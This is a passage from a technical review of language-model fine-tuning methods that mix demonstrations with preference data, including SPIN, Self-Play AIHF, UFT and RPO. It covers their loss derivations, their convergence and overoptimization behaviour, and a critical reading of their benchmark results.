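The best-known method of this kind is SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Training runs in rounds. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt, and a new policy minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\ell\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

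where $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic loss. Since $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the winner. The model $\pi_t$ is both the opponent and the reference, and the newly trained policy takes over both roles in the next round.

Self-Play AIHF, the third variant that Li and colleagues propose alongside AIHF and Direct AIHF, keeps the reference fixed and adds real comparisons:

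$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta).$$

Other methods use demonstrations alone. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* proposes RFT, which trains a separate reward model, and IRFT, which uses the policy's implicit reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* also trains a separate reward model, by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y'))$.

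| Method | Source of the losing response | Reference | Real comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Model from the previous round | Replaced every round | No |
| Self-Play AIHF | Current policy, sampled once per epoch | Fixed | Yes |
| IRFT | Current policy, sampled a chosen number of times | Fixed | No |
| RFT | Current policy; in the experiments, only the starting policy | Fixed | No |
| *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | Policy optimized for the latest reward model | Fixed | No |

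### With a linear loss, the contest is supervised fine-tuning

The contest comes from maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. A demonstration's log-likelihood contains $-\log Z(x)$, and *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* rewrites this as a minimization over policies:

$$\max_r\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;y'\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\beta}\right]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

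The reward gap enters linearly, so the matching contest loss is $\ell(z)=-z$. IRFT substitutes the implicit reward, which gives the update direction $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$. If $y'$ is a fresh sample from $\pi_\theta$, the second term averages to zero, as the previous section showed. The expected update is therefore exactly that of supervised fine-tuning, and the samples only add noise. According to the paper, the contrast between the two rewards helps its methods tell preferred responses from rejected ones, but this version of IRFT has no contrast on average.

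The linear loss also requires fresh samples. Suppose the opponent stays fixed and produces some response 31% of the time, while demonstrators produce it 30% of the time. The loss then falls without limit as the new policy's probability for that response approaches zero. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss to avoid this kind of unbounded decrease.

As in AIHF's comparison term, the logistic loss multiplies each pair's update by $1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y'))$. At the start of a SPIN round, the policy equals its reference, so every reward gap is zero and every weight is one half. In expectation, the first step is again a supervised fine-tuning step, scaled by $\beta/2$. The methods diverge only after that, when the loss pushes down the likelihood of a sample with a high implicit reward harder than that of a sample with a low one.

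### What the logistic loss learns

Let $\pi_D$ be the demonstrators' distribution and hold the opponent $\pi_t$ fixed. Consider the pairs that contain two particular responses, $a$ and $b$. The demonstration is $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_D(a)\,\pi_t(b)$ and $b$ with probability proportional to $\pi_D(b)\,\pi_t(a)$, so

$$P(a\text{ is the demonstration}) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_D(a)}{\pi_t(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_D(b)}{\pi_t(b)}\right).$$

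This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log(\pi_D/\pi_t)$, which measures how much more often demonstrators write a response than the opponent does. With enough data and a flexible model, the logistic loss recovers that reward up to a constant for each prompt.

In SPIN, the implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. Setting it equal to the fitted reward gives the result that Chen and colleagues prove for the next model:

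$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$, the model matches the demonstrators exactly after one round. A larger $\beta$ moves it only part of the way, and a smaller one makes it overshoot. Suppose that demonstrators write A 70% of the time, and the opponent writes A and B equally often. With $\beta=0.1$, the next model writes A 99.98% of the time. The following round corrects this excess but overshoots in the other direction, so the resulting model practically never writes A.

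Each complete round multiplies the error in the log-odds by $1-1/\beta$, which shrinks the error only if $\beta>\tfrac12$. Chen and colleagues prove that a model matching the demonstrators is a stopping point, but their conclusion that training naturally converges there doesn't follow for small $\beta$. Real runs stop well before the loss reaches its minimum, which limits the overshoot, and Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\beta$ as the model approaches the demonstrators.

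A fixed reference changes the target. In Self-Play AIHF, the text of the samples is treated as constant when the gradient is computed, and the opponent is the policy itself. At a fixed point, the policy's implicit reward must equal the reward that the logistic loss would fit against the policy's own samples:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \log\frac{\pi_D}{\pi} + \text{a constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_D^{\,1/(1+\beta)}.$$

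This generalizes the two-response result given earlier for AIHF. The policy stops between the reference and the demonstrators, and its implicit reward is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_D}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \text{a constant}.$$

Maximum likelihood would infer the same reward without the factor $1/(1+\beta)$. That factor shrinks the reward by 9% at $\beta=0.1$ and by 50% at $\beta=1$. SPIN's final policy avoids this shrinkage because its reference is updated every round. But its implicit reward in each round only distinguishes demonstrators from the previous round's model, so it becomes flat as training succeeds. Recovering a reward from SPIN that does not flatten would require comparing the final policy with the original model.

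How often the samples are refreshed also matters when the reference is fixed. If each round were optimized exactly, the error would be multiplied by $-1/\beta$ every round, so the policy would converge only for $\beta>1$. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* sets $\beta=1$, so its policy would alternate between the reference and the demonstrators forever. Once the policy matched the demonstrators, the next reward model would have no difference to learn from, and the policy would return to the reference. Taking small steps and refreshing the samples often avoids this.

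### Adding the contest to real comparisons

Under the shared-reward model, a label that records who wrote a response can still be evidence about the reward. Suppose demonstrators follow the reward at temperature $\beta_D$, so that $\pi_D\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_D}$, and every losing response is drawn from the reference. The reward implied by these comparisons is $\log(\pi_D/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which equals $r/\beta_D$ plus a constant, while the reward implied by annotators' preferences is $r$. The demonstration and preference terms therefore agree if $\beta_D=1$, meaning that demonstrators write as consistently as annotators judge. The plain likelihood term agrees with the preference term only if $\beta_D=\beta$, which is much less plausible at DPO's default of 0.1. Comparing demonstrations with reference samples thus largely avoids the temperature problem that affects Direct AIHF.

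Sampling from the current policy brings the problem back. In the earlier two-response example with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the better response makes up 73% of demonstrations and 88% of the optimal policy's samples. Among pairs that contain one of each response, the demonstration is the better one 73% of the time when the model's sample comes from the reference, but only 27% of the time when it comes from the optimal policy. Once the policy is better than the demonstrators, the synthetic labels mark the worse response as preferred in most of these pairs, while annotators still prefer the better one.

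If there were as many demonstrations as real comparisons, Self-Play AIHF would estimate a gap of about 0.63 in this example, only slightly better than the 0.61 from adding a plain likelihood term. The estimate would be 1, regardless of the weight on the contest, if the losing responses were drawn only from the reference.

The contest also has a drawback that the likelihood term doesn't have. It amplifies every systematic difference between the demonstrators and the opponent, including those unrelated to quality. If 60% of demonstrations and 50% of the reference's responses open with a greeting, training against the reference with $\beta=0.1$ produces a policy that greets the user 98% of the time. Maximum likelihood would produce greetings 60% of the time. Developers want this amplification from preference training when the difference reflects the reward. In a favourable example from Chen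 and colleagues, the question is how people commute in Southampton. The demonstration says that it has no current data, whereas the model's own answer invents precise percentages. After one round, the model stops inventing them. The labels don't distinguish this improvement from the increase in greetings, so real comparisons are needed to tell them apart.

### Results from demonstrations alone

Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a Mistral 7B model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, reusing 50,000 of the same prompts. Its average on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14% to 63.16% over four rounds, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average, while two more epochs of ordinary SFT on the full dataset added less than one. After two rounds, the SPIN model surpassed a model trained from the same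 starting point with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4.

This difference would be puzzling if the contest and the likelihood had the same target. One possible explanation is the amplification at small $\beta$, which pushes the model past the demonstrators' frequencies, where SFT stops. Another is that SFT on a few familiar answers mostly teaches the model to memorize them, while the model's own samples contain the mistakes it still makes. Either way, the demonstrations came from an OpenAI model, so much of the gain may come from imitating a stronger chat model more closely.

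Later tests found smaller gains. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SPIN raised a similar Mistral model's average from 59.46% to 60.35%. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports that SPIN first improved the same model's MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.16, then reduced it to 3.29 in the second round. The TruthfulQA score ended 10 points above the starting model's, and the GSM8K score ended 15 points below. The overshoot calculation would predict a second-round collapse at small $\beta$, though poor training settings could also cause it. Both papers propose competing methods and share two authors, so they are not independent replications.

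More frequent sampling has not clearly helped. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* compared sampling schedules over four epochs with the 7-billion-parameter model. Two batches of samples gave an average of 61.02%, ten gave 61.03% and sixteen gave 60.25%. The paper describes SPIN as a special case of IRFT. This is true for the first batch, when the reference, the opponent and the starting model are all the same, but in later rounds SPIN replaces its reference, while IRFT, as written, does not.

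The most direct test of whether authorship labels reveal preferences is to score the resulting reward model on real preferences. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using 10,000 summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter model as demonstrations. The reward model was trained only to distinguish these from the smaller model's summaries, yet its accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose over successive rounds. The small model's win rate against the large one, judged by a GPT-4 model, increased from 24% to 33%. But the large model had itself been trained with RLHF on human comparisons of summaries, so its writing already contained the preference information that the reward model recovered. The result is therefore weaker evidence about demonstrations by people who have never seen a comparison. A similar problem affects the RFT experiment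 in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, which used the same reward model to select the 10,000 best demonstrations and to score the results.

On UltraChat, the separate reward model in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* averaged 69.78% on RewardBench after two rounds, close to the 71.15% that Li and colleagues report for a reward model trained on real comparisons. But the two models' scores differed sharply by category. The model trained on demonstrations scored 87.88% on reasoning and 48.92% on safety, which is no better than guessing, while the one trained on comparisons scored 69.22% and 63.69%. A reward model trained to tell a chat model's answers from a weaker model's evidently learns a lot about sound reasoning but very little about which requests to refuse.

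SPIN's implicit reward averaged only 38.89% on the same benchmark. A DPO model's implicit reward scored just 51.21% in Li and colleagues' test, so self-play is not the only reason implicit rewards do badly there.

### Self-Play AIHF

Li and colleagues tested Self-Play AIHF in the same two settings as their other methods. The Pythia columns show the reward model's score with 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and the Mistral column shows the average across the six benchmarks.

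| Method | Pythia-1B, 5,000 | Pythia-1B, 10,000 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN (no comparisons) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 60.35% |
| DPO (no demonstrations) | 0.463 | 0.474 | 63.19% |
| Direct AIHF | 0.752 | 0.798 | 64.29% |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.640 | 0.674 | 64.50% |

With Pythia, Self-Play AIHF beat DPO but barely improved on SPIN. Its scores varied by about 0.1 between runs, so adding real comparisons to self-play had no clear benefit. Direct AIHF, which uses a plain likelihood term, did better in both settings.

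With Mistral, Self-Play AIHF instead led Direct AIHF by 0.2 points on average. That lead comes entirely from GSM8K, where Self-Play AIHF scored 44.20% and Direct AIHF 39.80%. On the other five benchmarks, Self-Play AIHF averaged 0.6 points less. Its advantage over DPO likewise comes from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Together, the two experiments give no reason to train demonstrations to win against the model's samples instead of using a likelihood term. They also do not test the better-founded version of this training, in which the reference model generates all the losing responses and annotators' comparisons provide the rest of the training signal.

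### Giving demonstrations the maximum score

UFT (Unified Fine-Tuning) puts demonstrations and feedback into one loss without generating any losing responses. It treats a demonstration as a response that somebody rated 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fits the implicit reward to that rating:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y))-1\big)^2\Big].$$

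Rated responses use the same kind of loss, with their own scores in place of 1. *UFT* gives what it calls a heuristic proof that this loss can replace SFT, since both raise the probability of demonstrations. However, UFT multiplies each demonstration's SFT gradient by $2\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta)\,(1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta))^2$. This factor starts at $\beta/4$ for every demonstration and shrinks as the implicit reward rises. The experiments use $\beta=0.01$, so the implicit reward changes slowly, and UFT on demonstrations alone stays close to reweighted SFT. The paper attributes UFT's advantage over SFT to a KL term that keeps the model near its starting point, but the loss contains no such penalty. The reference model only affects how quickly each demonstration loses influence.

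Fitting an absolute score also conflicts with how a policy represents rewards. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels in DPO, but UFT drops it. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, both excellent, and the reference model generates each half the time. Their probabilities can't both rise, so at least one must have an implicit reward of zero or less, and a score of at most 0.5, however highly people rate it. So even if demonstrators and raters share a reward, UFT doesn't fit it.

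The experiments trained Mistral 7B on 20,000 examples from UltraChat and 20,000 from HelpSteer2, a feedback dataset. On a newer set of six benchmarks, UFT averaged 32.81%, against 29.16% for the best method that ran SFT before preference training. Almost nine-tenths of that gap comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. However, the sequential baselines look unusually weak. After preference training, their AlpacaEval win rates fell from 8.07% to between 0.64% and 1.34%, and their answers became more than five times as long. With Qwen 32B, where the baselines did not degrade in this way, UFT led the best of them by 1.3 points on the newer benchmarks and 0.7 on the older ones.

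UFT pools demonstrations with feedback data, so adding demonstrations automatically increases their influence. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 16,000 to 260,000 while keeping the feedback data fixed lowered the TruthfulQA score from 56.7% to 50.2% and barely changed the IFEval score, which went from 44.2% to 45.8%.

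## The likelihood term as protection against overestimated rewards

The methods so far use demonstrations because demonstrations may contain information about the reward. Liu and colleagues derive a loss of the same form as Direct AIHF's without assuming that the data include demonstrations. They want to prevent *overoptimization*. A reward estimated from a limited number of comparisons is too high for some responses and too low for others, and a policy trained to maximize it drifts towards the responses where it is too high. The errors are largest for responses unlike any in the comparisons. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), guards against these errors by making pessimistic assumptions about the rewards of such responses.

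### A policy for the worst plausible reward

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{P}}(r)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward $r$, averaged over $N$ comparisons. Ordinary reward modelling picks the reward that minimizes this loss and then looks for a good policy. RPO gives each policy its own, unfavourable reward, and picks the policy that does best under these conditions:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{P}}(r)\Big\}.$$

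The inner minimization selects a reward that fits the comparisons but gives the policy little advantage over a *baseline policy* $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The parameter $\eta$ sets the trade-off between fit and advantage. Where the comparisons determine the reward, lowering it slightly makes the fit much worse. Lowering the reward of a response that no annotator compared with anything doesn't affect the fit, so the worst-case reward for that response is as low as the class of rewards allows.

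The baseline is needed because comparisons only give information about differences in reward. Without it, the minimization could lower every reward by the same amount, which would make all policies look worse without distinguishing between them.

### From the worst case to a likelihood term

The derivation takes three steps. First, we swap the maximum and the minimum, which is valid under conditions discussed below. We then look for the best policy for each reward, which is easier than looking for the worst reward for each policy.

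The second step solves for that policy. The baseline's reward and the fit to the comparisons do not depend on $\pi$, so what remains is the KL-regularized problem from the beginning of this report. Its solution is the policy $\pi_r$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its maximum value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The whole problem becomes

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{P}}(r)\Big\}.$$

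The third step writes the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does. Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$ cancels the intractable sum:

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)=-\beta\log\pi_r(y_0\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x).$$

Training cannot change the last term. With the trainable policy in place of $\pi_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big].$$

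This is the combined loss with $\lambda=\eta\beta$ and the baseline's responses in the role of demonstrations.

The expression $\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y_0)$, averaged over the baseline's responses, is the largest KL-regularized advantage that any policy could have over the baseline. Minimizing it means looking for a reward under which the baseline is hard to beat. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning does the same for a demonstrator, and the contest in the previous section started from the same expression divided by $-\beta$. The two readings therefore share their mathematics as well as their final formula. On the evidence reading, we believe that the demonstrators were hard to beat, whereas in RPO we suppose this about the baseline as a precaution, even though it may be ordinary. The difference affects only which responses we are willing to use and how much weight we give them.

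### The guarantee and its conditions

Swapping the maximum and the minimum requires the class of rewards to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and *convex-like*. A class is convex-like if, for any two rewards in it and any weighted average of their objective values, some reward in the class has an objective value no higher than that average for every policy. Rewards that are linear in their weights, with weights from a convex set, meet this condition because the average of two such rewards is another one. The average of two neural networks is usually not a network of the same size, so for language models the swap is an approximation of unknown quality.

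The performance guarantee needs three more assumptions. The class has to contain the true reward $r^*$, all its rewards have to lie between 0 and some $R$, and the comparisons have to cover whichever policy $\pi$ we want to compete with. To make the last condition precise, write $\Delta_r(y,y')$ for the amount by which $r$ underestimates the true reward difference between two responses. The *coverage coefficient* is

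$$C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_r(y,y_0)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y_1,y_2)\sim\text{comparisons}}\big[\Delta_r(y_1,y_2)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

It is finite if a reward that is nearly right about the compared pairs cannot badly underestimate the policy's advantage over the baseline. Liu and colleagues then set $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and

$$\eta=\frac{\sqrt{24}\;\iota}{(1+e^R)^2\sqrt N},\qquad \iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)},$$

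where $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in the class closely. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected true reward of the RPO policy falls short of that of $\pi$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,\big(C(\pi)^2+1\big)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}.$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound, apart from a slow increase in $\iota$. The proof overstates an inequality between two measures of distance by a factor of two. Correcting it doubles the part of the bound that contains $C(\pi)^2$ but leaves the rate unchanged. The competing policy can be any covered policy, including the best one, but the theorem guarantees nothing about good responses that the comparisons do not cover.

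For a simple class of rewards, the bound is reasonable. With $R=1$, $\iota=10$, $C(\pi)=1$ and 60,000 comparisons, its first part is 0.69, while the largest possible shortfall is 1. However, the logarithm of $\mathcal{N}$ usually grows in proportion to the number of weights. At one unit per weight, a network with seven billion weights would have a bound in the thousands. The theorem explains why pessimism is sensible, but it does not guarantee the performance of any existing language model trained with RPO.

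Liu and colleagues extend the guarantee to prompts from a new distribution by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of a prompt's new probability to its old one. To argue that this ratio is bounded for their test prompts, they plot the embeddings of the test and training prompts along two principal axes and observe that they overlap. The embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, so overlap along two axes is weak evidence that the ratio is bounded.

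### The response that nobody compared

The three-response example from the start of the report shows the principle at its simplest. Liu and colleagues set the true rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ to 1, 0.5 and 0, and their reference probabilities to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. In the only comparison, $a$ beat $b$. DPO can then split the probability equally between $a$ and $c$, which makes its implicit reward for $c$ exceed that for $a$ by $\beta\log 4.5$, although the data contain no evidence in favour of $c$. A likelihood term on $a$ removes the probability from $c$.

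The example exaggerates the danger somewhat. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, as in the theorem, the best fit gives $a$ the maximum reward and $b$ the minimum, so the reward for $c$ can at most equal the reward for $a$. The policy then produces $c$ at most 18% of the time, which is still almost twice the reference probability, even though no evidence supports $c$.

We can also use the example to see how good the baseline has to be. The table gives the policy that minimizes the RPO loss for three baselines, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.005$.

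| Baseline | $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred response, $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The rejected response, $b$ | almost 1 | about $10^{-23}$ | 0 |
| The reference policy | 0.90 | almost 0 | 0.10 |

Even the rejected response $b$ works as a baseline. Its likelihood term pulls probability away from $c$, and the comparison, which has far more influence at this small weight, moves that probability to $a$. The theorem allows this choice because the comparison covers $b$. On the evidence reading, counting $b$ as a demonstration would be a mistake, because we know only that an annotator preferred another response to it.

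The reference policy is the weakest of the three baselines. It sometimes produces $c$, and its likelihood term keeps $c$ at exactly that share. The coverage coefficient is infinite here because a reward can be right about $a$ and $b$ and still overestimate the baseline by overestimating $c$. Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's responses as a possible baseline in practice, and in this example that choice would stop $c$ from becoming more common but not remove it.

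Pessimism can make RPO reject a better response. If $c$ were the best response, the comparison of $a$ with $b$ would look the same, and RPO would still remove $c$. If instead the only comparison had been $b$ against $c$, RPO with the preferred response as baseline would put all its probability on $b$ and never produce $a$, which is twice as good. Neither outcome violates the theorem, because the comparisons do not cover the better response.

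### Why preferred responses lose probability under DPO

Overoptimization might explain why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training, even though the loss is supposed to favour them. Liu and colleagues plot this fall for a 7-billion-parameter model over one epoch and show that RPO greatly reduces it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO also lowered the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses on a test set. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three.

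DPO's dependence on a difference permits this fall, but the fall also requires responses to share weights, as they do in a network. If every response had its own adjustable score, a small DPO step on a pair would always raise the probability of the preferred response.

Suppose response $a$ has one caveat, $b$ has none, and $c$ has three, which make it useless. The policy has a single weight $\theta$, and each caveat in a response multiplies its odds by $e^\theta$. Since $a$ beat $b$, the DPO loss keeps falling as $\theta$ rises, however large $\theta$ gets.

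| $\theta$ | $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The preferred response loses most of its probability to a response that no annotator saw. This is overoptimization in Liu and colleagues' sense, because the model learned from one comparison to favor caveats and now favors them even where they don't improve the response.

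A likelihood term on $a$ helps less here than in the original example, where any positive weight was enough. Setting the derivative of the RPO loss to zero shows that, at the minimum, the average number of caveats exceeds one by $\sigma(-\beta\theta)/\eta$. That average cannot exceed three, so with $\eta=0.005$ the model at the minimum assigns at least 99% probability to $a$ beating $b$, and it produces $c$ practically every time. Bringing $c$ down to 20% with $\beta=0.1$ would take an $\eta$ of about 7.5, 1,500 times larger. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the class of rewards does not contain the true one, since no reward that only rises or only falls with the number of caveats can put the three responses in their true order. Real networks are far more flexible, and real training stops long before the minimum, but the example shows that the protection depends on the weight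 once responses share parameters.

A preferred response can also lose probability when training is working correctly. The KL-regularized optimal policy lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below $\beta\log Z(x)$, including responses that are better than some alternative. With the true rewards above and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy reduces the probability of $b$ from 45% to 0.7%, because $a$ is better. If annotators had compared only $b$ with $c$, the preferred response would lose nearly all its probability under the optimal policy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a similar judgement by Razin and colleagues, who regard the fall as catastrophic only when the probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning.

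Where the probability goes therefore matters, and other researchers disagree with Liu and colleagues about it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that it can go to the response that was already most likely after supervised fine-tuning, even if that response is not a preferred one. Ren and Sutherland, also cited in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trace the effect to the part of DPO's gradient that pushes rejected responses down, which concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position. On these accounts, the fall comes from how gradient descent moves a softmax, so it could occur even when the reward estimate is accurate.

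The two explanations imply different results for larger datasets. If the cause is uncertainty about the reward, which more comparisons reduce, the best weight on the likelihood term should shrink as the dataset grows, as it does in the theorem; there is no reason to expect this if the cause is the gradient. Training the same model on subsets of different sizes from one preference dataset, and tuning the weight for each, would help distinguish the two explanations.

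Changing DPO's loss can also keep preferred responses from losing probability, without a likelihood term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with another measure. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, penalizes a preferred response more strongly as its probability falls below the reference, which pushes the probability back up. The share of responses that kept losing probability after the first epoch dropped from 99.63% to 4.21%. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* trained with DPO and a likelihood term together and saw little decline in the preferred responses, but it had no run without the term, so its results don't show whether the term caused the stability.

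### How much weight protection requires

The theorem's choice of $\eta$ and $\beta$ determines the effective number of demonstrations. Both are proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so the weight $\eta\beta$ is proportional to $1/N$, and multiplying it by the number of comparisons gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\eta\beta N=\frac{\sqrt{24}\;\iota}{(1+e^R)^2}.$$

The number of comparisons cancels, so it matters only through the slow growth of $\iota$. With $R=1$ and $\iota=10$, the likelihood term counts for about 3.5 demonstrations, whether there are a thousand comparisons or a hundred thousand. Under the evidence reading, by contrast, if developers collect one demonstration for every comparison, the term's weight stays at 1 and the effective number of demonstrations grows from a thousand to a hundred thousand.

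The contrast is weaker but remains if developers keep $\beta$ fixed and adjust only $\eta$. The effective number then grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. In either case, it depends on how complicated the class of rewards is, not on how many baseline responses are available. Extra baseline responses would make the estimate of the average in the likelihood term more precise, but they would not justify a higher weight.

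The weight needed for protection is not always tiny. A flexible reward class leaves more room for error, so the formula gives about 30,000 effective demonstrations for the seven-billion-parameter network considered above. But the bound is meaningless for that network. With 60,000 comparisons and $R=1$, it is informative only if the effective number of demonstrations is at most about ten.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues chose $\eta=0.005$ for both models by comparing validation results rather than by using the formula. They used $\beta=0.01$ for one model and $\beta=0.05$ for the other.

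| Starting model | Comparisons | $\beta$ | $\eta\beta$ | Effective number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | about 60,000 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 3 |
| Gemma 7B | about 7,000 | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 1.8 |

These numbers are close to the six effective demonstrations at which Direct AIHF scored best in Li and colleagues' tests, which also used a Mistral model and the same comparison data. Both results make it unlikely that each response in the likelihood term counts as an observation.

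The calculation assumes that the code multiplies $\eta$ by $\beta$, as the derivation requires. The paper does not specify this. If the code applied 0.005 directly, the effective numbers would be 300 and 35, still far below the number of preferred responses, but the effect on training would be much larger. At the start of training, DPO raises the log-probability of a preferred response with a coefficient of $\beta/2$. The derived weight adds 1% to that coefficient, whereas a weight of 0.005 would double it for the Mistral model and add 20% for Gemma. The large gap between the DPO and RPO curves is easier to explain if the code used 0.005 directly.

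### Tests against DPO

Both starting models had been through supervised fine-tuning, Mistral on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues and Gemma on about 10,000 examples from the Deita dataset. Liu and colleagues then trained each with DPO and with RPO, using the preferred responses from the comparisons as the baseline and leaving all other settings the same. GPT-4 judged the answers to held-out prompts from the comparison datasets. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, with or without a correction for length.

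| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other method, 150 prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 17.27% | 21.01% | 13.69% | 13.85% |

RPO is ahead on all eight measurements, but mostly by small amounts. A win rate over 150 prompts has a standard error of about four points, so neither 56% nor 54% is clearly different from a tie. Mistral has the largest gain on AlpacaEval, but it shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.1 after the length correction, which suggests that part of the gain comes from longer answers. Gemma's gain is 0.15 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

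DPO settings seem to matter more than the likelihood term. The official Zephyr model, trained with DPO on the same comparison data and from the same kind of starting model, scored 13.20% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Liu and colleagues' own DPO run scored eight points higher, a difference almost four times the further gain from RPO. A fair test of the likelihood term would tune DPO as carefully as RPO, including $\beta$ and the length of training, since stopping earlier also limits how far the policy can drift.

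A further experiment with Gemma used mathematics, science questions and programming. The likelihood term was averaged per token and had a coefficient of 0.2, and $\beta$ was 0.5. RPO solved 49.9% of the GSM8K problems, against 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the starting model. The gap between RPO and DPO is more than twice its standard error, which makes it the clearest result in the paper. RPO also gained 3.4 points on the easier set of science questions and 2.4 on the stricter version of a programming test. It tied on the standard version and lost 0.2 points on the harder science questions. For responses of about 400 tokens, the coefficient corresponds to between three and four effective demonstrations, so the weight was again tiny compared with the weight in a joint likelihood.

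More recent evidence gives some reason for caution about gains of this size. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li that compared 20 variants of DPO with the original and found none better after correcting for the number of tests.

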